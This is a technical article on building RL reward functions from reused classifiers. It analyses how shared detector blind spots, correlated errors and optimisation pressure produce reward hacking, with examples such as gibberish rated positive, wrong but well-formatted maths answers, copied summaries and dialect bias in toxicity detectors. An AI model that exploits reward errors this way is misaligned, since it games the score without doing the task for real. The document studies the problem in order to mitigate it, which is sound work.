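# Building a reward function from ready-made classifiers that share blind spots

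## What a reward assembled from classifiers is

A composite reward is a single training signal for a generative model, computed from the scores of several existing classifiers or scorers. A team that wants a chatbot to write civil and accurate text might take a toxicity classifier from a comment-moderation project, add a model that checks statements against a source, and train the chatbot to raise the sum of the two scores. Each component, used unchanged, is called a detector, whether it outputs the probability of a yes or a grade on a continuous scale.

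The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and score. The generative model in training is the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, map the field's older vocabulary onto language models: the policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), an episode is one complete response, and the reward typically arrives once, when the response ends. Training runs as a loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In symbols, the loop raises

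$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the data $D$, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $r$ the reward. No step of the loop involves a person, or any check that $r$ is right.

### Search, drift and reward hacking

A developer can also use a reward without training anything. Best-of-K draws K outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Training and best-of-K both shift the distribution of outputs from its starting point. This shift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) quotes an upper bound for best-of-K of $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at K = 16 and 3.2 at K = 64. Training can go much further. In *Fine-Tuning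 Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) let their policy move 6 nats on one writing task and 10 on another. By the bound, best-of-K would need roughly 60,000 samples per prompt to move 10 nats. Best-of-16 is therefore a much milder test of a reward than training can be.

To hold the policy back during training, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

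$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The policy that maximises this has a closed form, $\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If we split the reward into true quality and detector error, $r = q + \varepsilon$, the exponential becomes $e^{q/\beta}$ times $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, so an output the detector overrates by one point gains exactly as much probability as an output that really is one point better. With $\beta = 0.25$ the gain is a factor of $e^4$, about 55. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in total, but it does not distinguish movement due to quality from movement due to error.

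Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward's errors, without improving the output. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy against a sentiment classifier with the penalty switched off. The policy wrote gibberish like "flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes over-optimisation as producing nonsensical text, which is easy to spot by reading a sample. The summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) deteriorated more gradually. Human labellers judged that light optimisation against a learned reward model improved them. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

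### How a classifier's output becomes a reward

A classifier outputs a probability, which a developer can transform before using it as a reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds that a text was positive, $\log(p/(1-p))$. This is the logit, the classifier's raw output before the last step converts it to a probability. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used the logarithm of the probability that a source document entails (supports) its summary. A regression scorer, such as a model that predicts how highly people would rate an image, outputs a score rather than a probability. The output of a detector of something bad must be reversed, so a toxicity probability $p$ might enter the reward as $1-p$.

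With a single detector all these forms rank outputs identically, and best-of-K picks the same winner under any of them. In training, and in any sum with other detectors, the size of the gaps counts as well, and the sizes differ a lot:

| Improvement in the classifier's probability | Gain as probability | Gain as log-probability | Gain as log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
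| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

Log-probability increases a lot when a very poor output improves, but barely increases when a good one does. Log odds increase about as much from 99% to 99.9% as from 1% to 10%, so they keep pushing the policy toward higher probabilities even where a further gain is unlikely to reflect better text. The sentiment gibberish had a mean log-odds score of about 8, which is 3.4 points above the score at 99%.

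### Why test accuracy does not carry over

A detector's published accuracy is an average over texts that were written without the detector in mind. A policy trained against the detector produces a different distribution of texts. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs is bad but gets the detector's highest score, and that the detector is right about all the others. Its accuracy on a test set of these outputs would be 99.9%. A best-of-64 search would still have about a 6% chance of drawing at least one such bad output, which it would then select. Training is worse because each such output it finds becomes more likely in the next batch.

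In practice, detectors with nearly the same test accuracy can push a policy in different directions. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in random seeds. The models' accuracies on ordinary validation data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 outputs more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must be harmless, such as when two good summaries swap places.

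A classifier reward can still improve true quality. Roit and colleagues trained a summariser on BBC news articles against one entailment detector, with a KL penalty. The share of summaries that the detector passed rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters served as the anchor, an outside measure of true quality, and the share they judged faithful to the article rose from 27% to 57%. The detector was too generous both before and after training, with a pass rate nearly 40 points above the raters', though part of that gap arose because the raters were told to fail a summary for any slight deviation. They judged only 100 articles. Training also shortened the summaries from about 22 words to 18 and increased the share of words copied from the article. Raters preferred the shorter summaries for their conciseness and salience.

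A detector can also work as intended and still measure the wrong thing. The sentiment classifier in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments was trained on Amazon reviews, but the policy continued passages from novels. In 77% of contexts, labellers who were asked to choose positive and happy continuations preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained with the classifier, even when training included the KL penalty.

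### Redundant and complementary composites

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes combining reward models either as an ensemble or as a multi-objective problem. Both often use the same weighted sum, $R = \sum_j w_j s_j$, where $s_j$ is the score of detector $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, but they differ in what the scores measure.

In a redundant composite, every detector estimates the same property, so each score is the same true quality plus that detector's own error, $s_j = q + \varepsilon_j$. An example is five entailment models that all judge whether a summary is faithful. Disagreement among them is a sign of error, and averaging their scores removes the error they do not share. How much that is depends on the effective number of detectors, which the next section covers. In a complementary composite, each detector estimates a different property, $s_j = q_j + \varepsilon_j$.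 A toxicity detector and an entailment detector may disagree about a summary and both be right. Averaging their scores does not correct either one's errors, because a toxicity score is not evidence of whether a date in the summary is wrong.

A blind spot is a kind of bad output that a detector scores well, and the two designs come to share one in different ways. A redundant panel shares a blind spot when every member overrates outputs with the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which all the reward models in an ensemble rate a long-winded reply as good although it fails to answer the user. A complementary panel has a blind spot when the policy produces outputs with a flaw that no detector measures, even if each detector is perfectly accurate about its own property. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement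 Learning*. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under every reward they trained with, including one that combined a preference scorer and an object detector. Adding detectors for properties the panel already measures would help a redundant panel if the new detectors make different errors, but it would not help when the panel is missing a property.

A complementary reward can also fail when none of its components has a blind spot. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns two of the three possible points, so the format and length rewards outweighed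 the correctness check even though it caught every one of these answers.

Actual composites are rarely purely complementary or purely redundant. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) combined ready-made reward models from Hugging Face, a public repository. For summaries, it paired a model that focused on completeness with one that evaluated factuality, so the two were complementary. For most of its other text tasks, the models all rated whether an answer was adequate and differed in architecture and training procedure, so they were closer to redundant.

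### A short history

Composite rewards for text predate the current generation of language models. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, rewarded a summariser with an entailment classifier and with a version of ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, that was reweighted by a classifier of important phrases. They alternated the two rewards from one small batch to the next, so they didn't have to choose weights for combining them. Very short sentences scored misleadingly high on entailment, a blind spot which they corrected by hand, multiplying the entailment score by the summary's length relative to the reference. The shrinking summaries of 2023 suggest the same blind spot.

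Ziegler and colleagues used their review classifier mainly as a stand-in for human judges, and later trained reward models on human comparisons. Ready-made classifiers remained in use, and one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats a public sentiment classifier as the "ground-truth" reward. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but because the classifier's scores count as correct by definition, its mistakes are hidden.

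Image generation took up composites with more enthusiasm, having no exact checker to fall back on. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, assembled four kinds of detector:

- A preference scorer, trained on human rankings of synthetic images, gives an overall grade.
- An object detector gives one point for each object in the prompt that it finds, averaged over objects, with further rules for positions and counts.
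- A question-answering model receives queries such as "a red dog?", and its score is the probability of yes divided by the probabilities of yes and no together.
- An alignment scorer does the same with the entire prompt.

The reward is the plain average of whichever detectors are in use. The researchers wanted breadth and expected averaging to stop the policy from hacking any single detector. Their final system averages three detectors and leaves out the alignment scorer. Averaging all four did worse on all six benchmark measures they report.

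In 2026, Yuan and colleagues described mixing rules, automatic evaluators and learned reward models as increasingly standard in language-model training. Yang and colleagues found that practitioners typically resort to fixed weighted sums to combine such signals.

### Why developers reuse detectors

The most obvious reason to use an automatic reward is that training produces too many outputs for people to grade. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes per policy and used 60,000 human comparisons for their largest summarisation runs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a reward model removes the need to ask people to grade every output, but a custom reward model still needs its own labels. Roit and colleagues point out that this feedback is expensive and must be collected again for each new task, whereas an entailment classifier already exists and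 applies to many tasks. The classifier also compares the summary directly with the source, so training needs no reference summaries. New labels would also be noisy. When the researchers on Ziegler and colleagues' team chose the best of four samples, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

The developer gives up control over the detector's base model, its training data, the source of its labels and any teacher model it learned from. The developer can easily introduce overlaps without noticing. The entailment detector that Roit and colleagues used was a fine-tuned T5-XXL, and so was their largest policy.

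### The running example

Take an assistant that summarises documents for an organisation. Its developers have no budget for new labels, so they download a toxicity detector, an entailment detector and a general quality scorer, and they reward each summary with

$$R = w_T\,(1 - p_{\text{tox}}) + w_E\, p_{\text{ent}} + w_Q\, s_{\text{qual}}$$

where $p_{\text{tox}}$ is the probability that the summary is toxic, $p_{\text{ent}}$ the probability that the document supports it, and $s_{\text{qual}}$ the quality grade. On paper this is a complementary composite. If the developers add a second entailment detector for safety, that part of it becomes redundant.

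Suppose the document is an inspection report which concludes that a bridge must close, and the policy returns one sentence copied from page two: "Inspectors visited the site in March and photographed each pier." The sentence is civil and the document supports it word for word, so two detectors correctly give it full marks, as would a second entailment detector. Only the quality scorer could mark it down for omitting the closure, and whether it does depends on where its labels came from. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarise news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, although it copied whole sentences in 98% of cases. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A quality scorer trained on labels like those would also grade the bridge summary highly, so all three terms of the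 reward would push the policy towards copying.

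## When detector errors cancel and when they add up

Averaging several detectors removes the errors that differ between them and leaves the errors they share. A short derivation gives the exact size of the remaining error. Its effect on the output needs a separate calculation, because optimisation favours outputs on which the error is unusually large and positive.

### The variance of a combined error

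Take a redundant panel of $J$ detectors that score the same property on a common scale. For a fixed prompt, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each score as

$$s_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + \varepsilon_j(y)$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every output to that prompt, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the error that varies from output to output and averages zero. The offset is harmless for selection. A detector that gives every summary of a document 0.2 too much still picks the same winner, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-K under such a detector cannot make quality decline as K grows. Only $\varepsilon_j$ can change which output wins.

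With weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, the combined score is $q$ plus a constant plus $\sum_j w_j \varepsilon_j$. The variance of that last term is

$$v = \sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k \,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_j, \varepsilon_k) = w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table with each detector's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. If all detectors have error variance $\sigma^2$, mean error correlation $\rho$ and weight $1/J$, the diagonal contributes $J$ terms of $\sigma^2/J^2$ and the rest of the table contributes $J(J-1)$ terms that average $\rho\sigma^2/J^2$:

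$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

For four detectors with $\sigma^2 = 1$, uncorrelated errors give $v = 0.25$. A correlation of 0.6 adds $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, which brings $v$ to 0.70. The effective number of detectors is $\sigma^2/v = J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, which is 4 in the uncorrelated case and 1.43 in the correlated one. The four correlated detectors therefore reduce error variance only as much as about 1.43 uncorrelated detectors would.

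As $J$ grows, the $1/J$ term vanishes and $\rho\sigma^2$ remains. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand detectors would still leave a variance of $0.60\sigma^2$, and the effective number of detectors cannot exceed $1/\rho = 1.67$. Real panels run into this limit too. The nine language-model judges that Kohli (2026) tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

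Suppose each detector's error is $\varepsilon_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all detectors and the $u_j$ are independent. The average error of $J$ detectors then has variance $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$, so adding detectors cannot reduce the variance below a floor of $\mathrm{Var}(c)$. Disagreement between the detectors depends only on the $u_j$, because $c$ shifts all the scores equally. The detectors can therefore agree closely on an output that they all overrate, and this shared error cannot be detected from their scores without an anchor.

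Adding a detector can make an equal-weighted average worse. Suppose one detector has an error variance of 1 and a second, independent one has 4. Their average has variance $(1+4)/4 = 1.25$, more than the first detector has alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance rises to 1.85. Better weights would avoid this increase, but choosing them requires an estimate of the error covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

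The formula $w^\top \Sigma w$ also holds for a complementary composite. Averaging does not correct errors in such a composite, but correlated errors still do harm. If the toxicity detector and the quality scorer both overrate very short summaries, their errors add up on those summaries.

### What best-of-K does with the remaining error

Suppose that true quality across the policy's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, and that the combined error is normal with variance $v$ and independent of quality. The reward then has variance $1+v$. On average, the highest of K rewards is $m_K\sqrt{1+v}$, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (about 1.77 for K = 16). Quality accounts for a fraction $1/(1+v)$ of that, and error for the rest:

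$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{m_K}{\sqrt{1+v}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{v\, m_K}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

| Reward, with best-of-16 | $v$ | Expected quality of the winner | Expected error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Four detectors, correlation 0 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Four detectors, correlation 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| One detector | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

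Three extra detectors improve quality by 0.33 if their errors are independent, and by about 0.1 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The last column shows the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains it by analogy with an auction, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the error averages zero over all outputs, but the outputs that win tend to be ones whose scores were too high.

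The table also suggests that a panel will reduce the reward's overstatement more than it improves the output. Using four independent detectors instead of one cuts the error in the winner's score by 0.85, over twice the gain in quality. Afrin and Shihab found the same imbalance with five real judges that picked among 32 attempts at grade-school maths problems. Compared with single judges, the full panel reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on their standardised scale and raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 0.3. The generator got only 3% of its attempts right, so any panel had few correct answers to pick.

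### A bound on the overstatement

Real errors need not be normal. Afrin and Shihab prove bounds under a weaker condition, that the combined error is sub-Gaussian: its tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with some variance $v$. Apart from the constant offset, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is then at most

$$\sqrt{2 v \log K}$$

and the expected regret, meaning the quality lost relative to the best of the K candidates, is at most twice that. The theorem further assumes that the scores share a scale and that the candidates come from a declared distribution under which the errors average zero. It does not require the candidates to be independent of one another.

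At K = 16, the bound on overstatement is 1.18 for $v = 0.25$ and 1.97 for $v = 0.70$, two to three times the values in the table. In simulations with normal errors over 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, the largest overstatement was 56% of its bound and the largest regret was 12% of its bound. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting a loss. The bound depends on $v$ and $\log K$ only through their product, so raising the correlation among four detectors from 0 to 0.6 has the same effect on it as raising K from 16 to about 2,350.

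Two of the theorem's assumptions are hard to guarantee. A measured covariance matrix describes typical errors but does not show how fast the tails shrink, so the theorem's $v$ may be larger than the measured variance. The result extends to a search that adapts as it goes, but only if the errors stay centred and sub-Gaussian given everything the search has seen so far. Afrin and Shihab say this condition can fail when the policy is training on the reward, which is the case developers care about most.

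### Why quality can decline

Since $m_K$ keeps growing with K, the normal model predicts that more search always helps. With four detectors at a correlation of 0.6, best-of-64 would reach a quality of about 1.80, slightly better than best-of-16 with a perfect reward. The model cannot explain the summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which improved under light optimisation and then got worse with more.

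If error and quality are jointly normal, even if they are correlated, expected quality is a linear function of the reward, so drawing more samples either raises expected quality throughout or lowers it from the first extra sample. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish these two patterns from two others, a rise followed by a decline and a decline followed by a rise. A rise followed by a decline requires heavy-tailed errors, a more complex relationship between error and quality, or a policy that changes what it produces.

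A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. When the sum of quality and an independent heavy-tailed error is very large, the error is almost always responsible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of outputs above a reward threshold returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the error has sufficiently light tails and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results in which an error with a heavy enough tail makes further optimisation harmful.

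A KL penalty does not help against heavy tails. A policy can raise the probability of outputs with reward above some very high $t$ to about $c/t$, which raises its average reward by roughly $c$, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Best-of-K is safer in this respect because the selected output's reward grows at most like a power of $\log K$ for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2026). This bound limits the reward but does not guarantee that the selected output is good.

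It isn't clear that reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model with one open reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Developers who use ready-made classifiers can rule out heavy tails by using the classifiers' probabilities, which are bounded between 0 and 1. Log odds don't offer the same guarantee because they are unbounded.

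Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines seen in earlier experiments to errors that depend on quality, and they give an example in which a little dependence is enough to cause a decline. Quality is standard normal. The detector is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but it makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on the mediocre outputs in between. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Average quality is about 0.56 for outputs with a reward above 0, 0.74 for those above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.34 for those above 3. The last average is so low because about 97% of the outputs with a reward above 3 are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

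*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for answers that are either right or wrong. The rewards of right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers are normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after roughly $K^*$ samples, where

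$$\log K^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With a gap of 1 between the means and $\sigma_c = 1$, $K^*$ is about 3,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.25 and about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is a crude approximation for K as small as 7, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to $\sigma_w$, which average accuracy does not measure. More detectors would help only to the extent that the extra spread on wrong answers differs between them.

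Both $v$ and $\rho$ depend on the distribution of outputs being scored. They stay fixed in best-of-K, where every candidate comes from the same starting model, but they can change during training because the policy's outputs change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Detectors trained on the same data would share those regions, so a correlation of 0.2 measured on the starting model's outputs may not hold after a thousand training steps.

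### When every detector must pass

A developer may instead reward an output only if every detector passes it. The relevant error rate is then the joint miss rate, the share of bad outputs that all the detectors wrongly pass. If three detectors each miss 10% of bad outputs, and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

If the misses have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, any two detectors both miss $0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 4.6\%$ of bad outputs. The rate at which all three miss depends on how the correlation arises, and two models give different rates.

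Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, assumes that each bad output has its own probability of fooling any given detector, and that this probability varies across outputs according to a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The pairwise correlation is $1/(a+b+1)$, so $a = 0.15$ and $b = 1.35$ fit the example. The joint miss rate is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\cdot\frac{a+2}{a+b+2} = 0.10 \times 0.46 \times 0.61 = 2.8\%$$

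The factors grow because each later detector is left with only the bad outputs that the earlier ones missed. The second detector misses 46% of the bad outputs that got past the first, and the third misses 61% of those that got past both.

In the other model, from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a share $\pi$ of bad outputs fools every detector, and each detector independently misses a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the rest. Setting $\pi$ to 4.26% and $\alpha_0$ to 6% reproduces the 10% miss rate and the correlation of 0.4. The joint miss rate is then $\pi + (1-\pi)\alpha_0^3 = 4.3\%$.

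| Detectors that must all pass | Independent misses | Beta-binomial | Common blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The correlated models are indistinguishable with two detectors but differ by a factor of seven with ten. In the last column, seven extra detectors make almost no difference. The pairwise figures for three detectors are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0 to 4.6%. If the joint rate is 0, any two detectors both miss 4.6% of bad outputs, but the third always catches those. Chen states the general result that, for three or more models, no statistic computed from pairwise correlations can determine how often all of them fail.

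Optimisation magnifies these small percentages. Among 64 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes all three detectors is about 6% with independent misses, 84% under the beta-binomial model and 94% with a common blind spot. Adding good candidates to the pool only partly solves the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a system submits a random candidate from those that pass, its success rate levels off at the share of passing candidates that are good, however many it draws. If 10% of the policy's outputs are good and the detectors pass all of them, that limit is 99%, 80% or 72% in the three cases.

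The figures for 64 candidates assume that the detectors' verdicts on different candidates are independent. But *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a single verifier's errors were correlated within a group, which is the set of responses that GRPO training samples for one prompt and compares by reward. In the extreme case where all 64 candidates have the same flaw, the chance that any of them passes drops back to 4.3%, but if one passes, they all do. Adding more detectors would not remove this correlation between candidates.

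Chen also measured joint failure, but in models that answer questions, not in detectors. The 67 models, from 21 providers, were all wrong together on 5.2% of 330 competition maths problems. A statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. There was no such underestimate for pairs of models, but it appeared and grew as the pool got larger, as a common blind spot would imply. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, and its confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

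The question format greatly affected how often all the models failed on the same question. At least one model got each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, all the models failed on 10. Detectors can still share errors even though a pass or fail verdict is also a closed choice. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items with three possible labels, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

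### Each detector adds its own exploit

When detector scores are summed, independent errors give bad outputs more ways to win. A single detector that gives its top score to one bad output in a thousand spoils about 6% of best-of-64 searches. If a complementary composite has four such detectors, each overrating different outputs by enough to make them win, the figure is 23%. In a redundant average, the other three detectors would reduce the effect of each error by three quarters, but in a complementary sum they don't correct it because they measure something else.

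A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows a single bad component at work. A generator has three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Spurious score | Reward (0.6 × quality + 0.4 × spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a spot check of ordinary samples would reveal few problems. Expected quality rises from 0.74 for a single sample to 0.84 with best-of-4, then falls to 0.76 with best-of-16. With best-of-64 it is 0.54, because the rare output C appears in 73% of batches and is selected whenever it appears. The spurious score causes this decline even though the true-quality component is perfect and has the larger weight. With the true-quality component alone, larger batches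 would only have raised expected quality.

### Properties that nobody scores are traded away

Every calculation so far concerns errors in what the detectors measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses rewards that are accurate but incomplete. In its model, people value $L$ attributes, the reward covers fewer than $L$ of them, and limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing at once. If optimisation converges, every unscored attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute.

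Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares may not exceed 100, and the reward counts only the first two. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the optimiser shifts resources to the two scored attributes, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14 as the scored attributes approach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The reward rises throughout. This is another way for total value to rise and then fall, and it requires no detector error.

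Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be made arbitrarily large if an unscored attribute can fall far enough and if pushing any attribute to an extreme is either impossible or undesirable. But if an unscored attribute can be kept without lowering the score, or tends to improve along with a scored one, optimising the score creates no incentive to reduce it.

Summaries have this kind of trade-off because their length is limited. In the bridge example, each clause about the closure takes up words and adds a claim that the entailment detector might mark as unsupported. If the quality scorer does not reward coverage, adding three perfect, independent entailment detectors would not change the incentive to omit the closure.

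## Choosing the detectors and tracing what they share

The formulas for averaged errors and joint misses need an error correlation, and measuring one takes outputs whose true quality is known. Developers can read the detectors' documentation before they have any such outputs. A lineage audit organises that reading into a table with one row for each candidate detector and five columns:

- The base model that someone fine-tuned to make the detector. Fine-tuning leaves much of what a model learned in pretraining in place.
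- The training sets. Detectors that learned from the same examples tend to have the same gaps.
- The source of the labels, meaning the annotators or the model that decided which examples were bad.
- Any teacher models, whose outputs the detector learned to imitate.
- The definition that the labellers worked from. Two detectors may agree only because their labellers followed the same flawed instructions.

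The developer then marks every entry that appears in more than one row. The policy gets a row too, because detectors that resemble it tend to score its outputs too high.

Filling in a row can take some research. ThinkGuard is a guard model, a classifier that labels chatbot prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled prompts and replies. They added written critiques from two teacher models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Llama therefore appears twice in this row, as the base and as a teacher. Wen and colleagues mention that Llama Guard 2 also used BeaverTails, so a panel of ThinkGuard and Llama Guard 2 overlaps in at least two columns. If the policy is also a Llama model, its row overlaps with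 theirs too.

### Toxicity classifiers

Many public toxicity detectors trace back to Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In 2017 it launched the Perspective API, a free service that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw also published training data and ran competitions on it. One competition used about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. The company Unitary trained Detoxify, an open-source family of classifiers, on the data from these competitions. A panel of Perspective and Detoxify therefore relies largely on one source of labels, even though different companies developed them.

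An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the overlap. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, notes that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. High accuracy on such a benchmark shows that a detector reproduces the scheme, but the benchmark will miss the detector's errors on any kind of comment that the scheme itself mislabels.

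The labeling scheme also differs from Jigsaw's public definition, which says a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Annotators could apply the label when only one of these two conditions held. Detectors trained on those labels can therefore agree that a brusque comment is toxic even if it wouldn't make anyone leave.

The best-known shared errors are false alarms. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, published in 2018, Dixon and colleagues found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) traced a similar problem to the labels of several widely used datasets, where markers of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings. Classifiers trained on those datasets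 were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Hartmann and colleagues also list reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech as sources of false alarms. They add that Perspective has a blind spot for hate speech that depends on background knowledge, which it systematically misses.

When a detector supplies the reward, the policy is trained to avoid text that the detector wrongly flags. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that simple interventions easily improved automatic toxicity scores, but made models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) reported the same kind of damage and attributed it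 to spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets. A second detector trained on those datasets would have reinforced the pressure to avoid wrongly flagged text.

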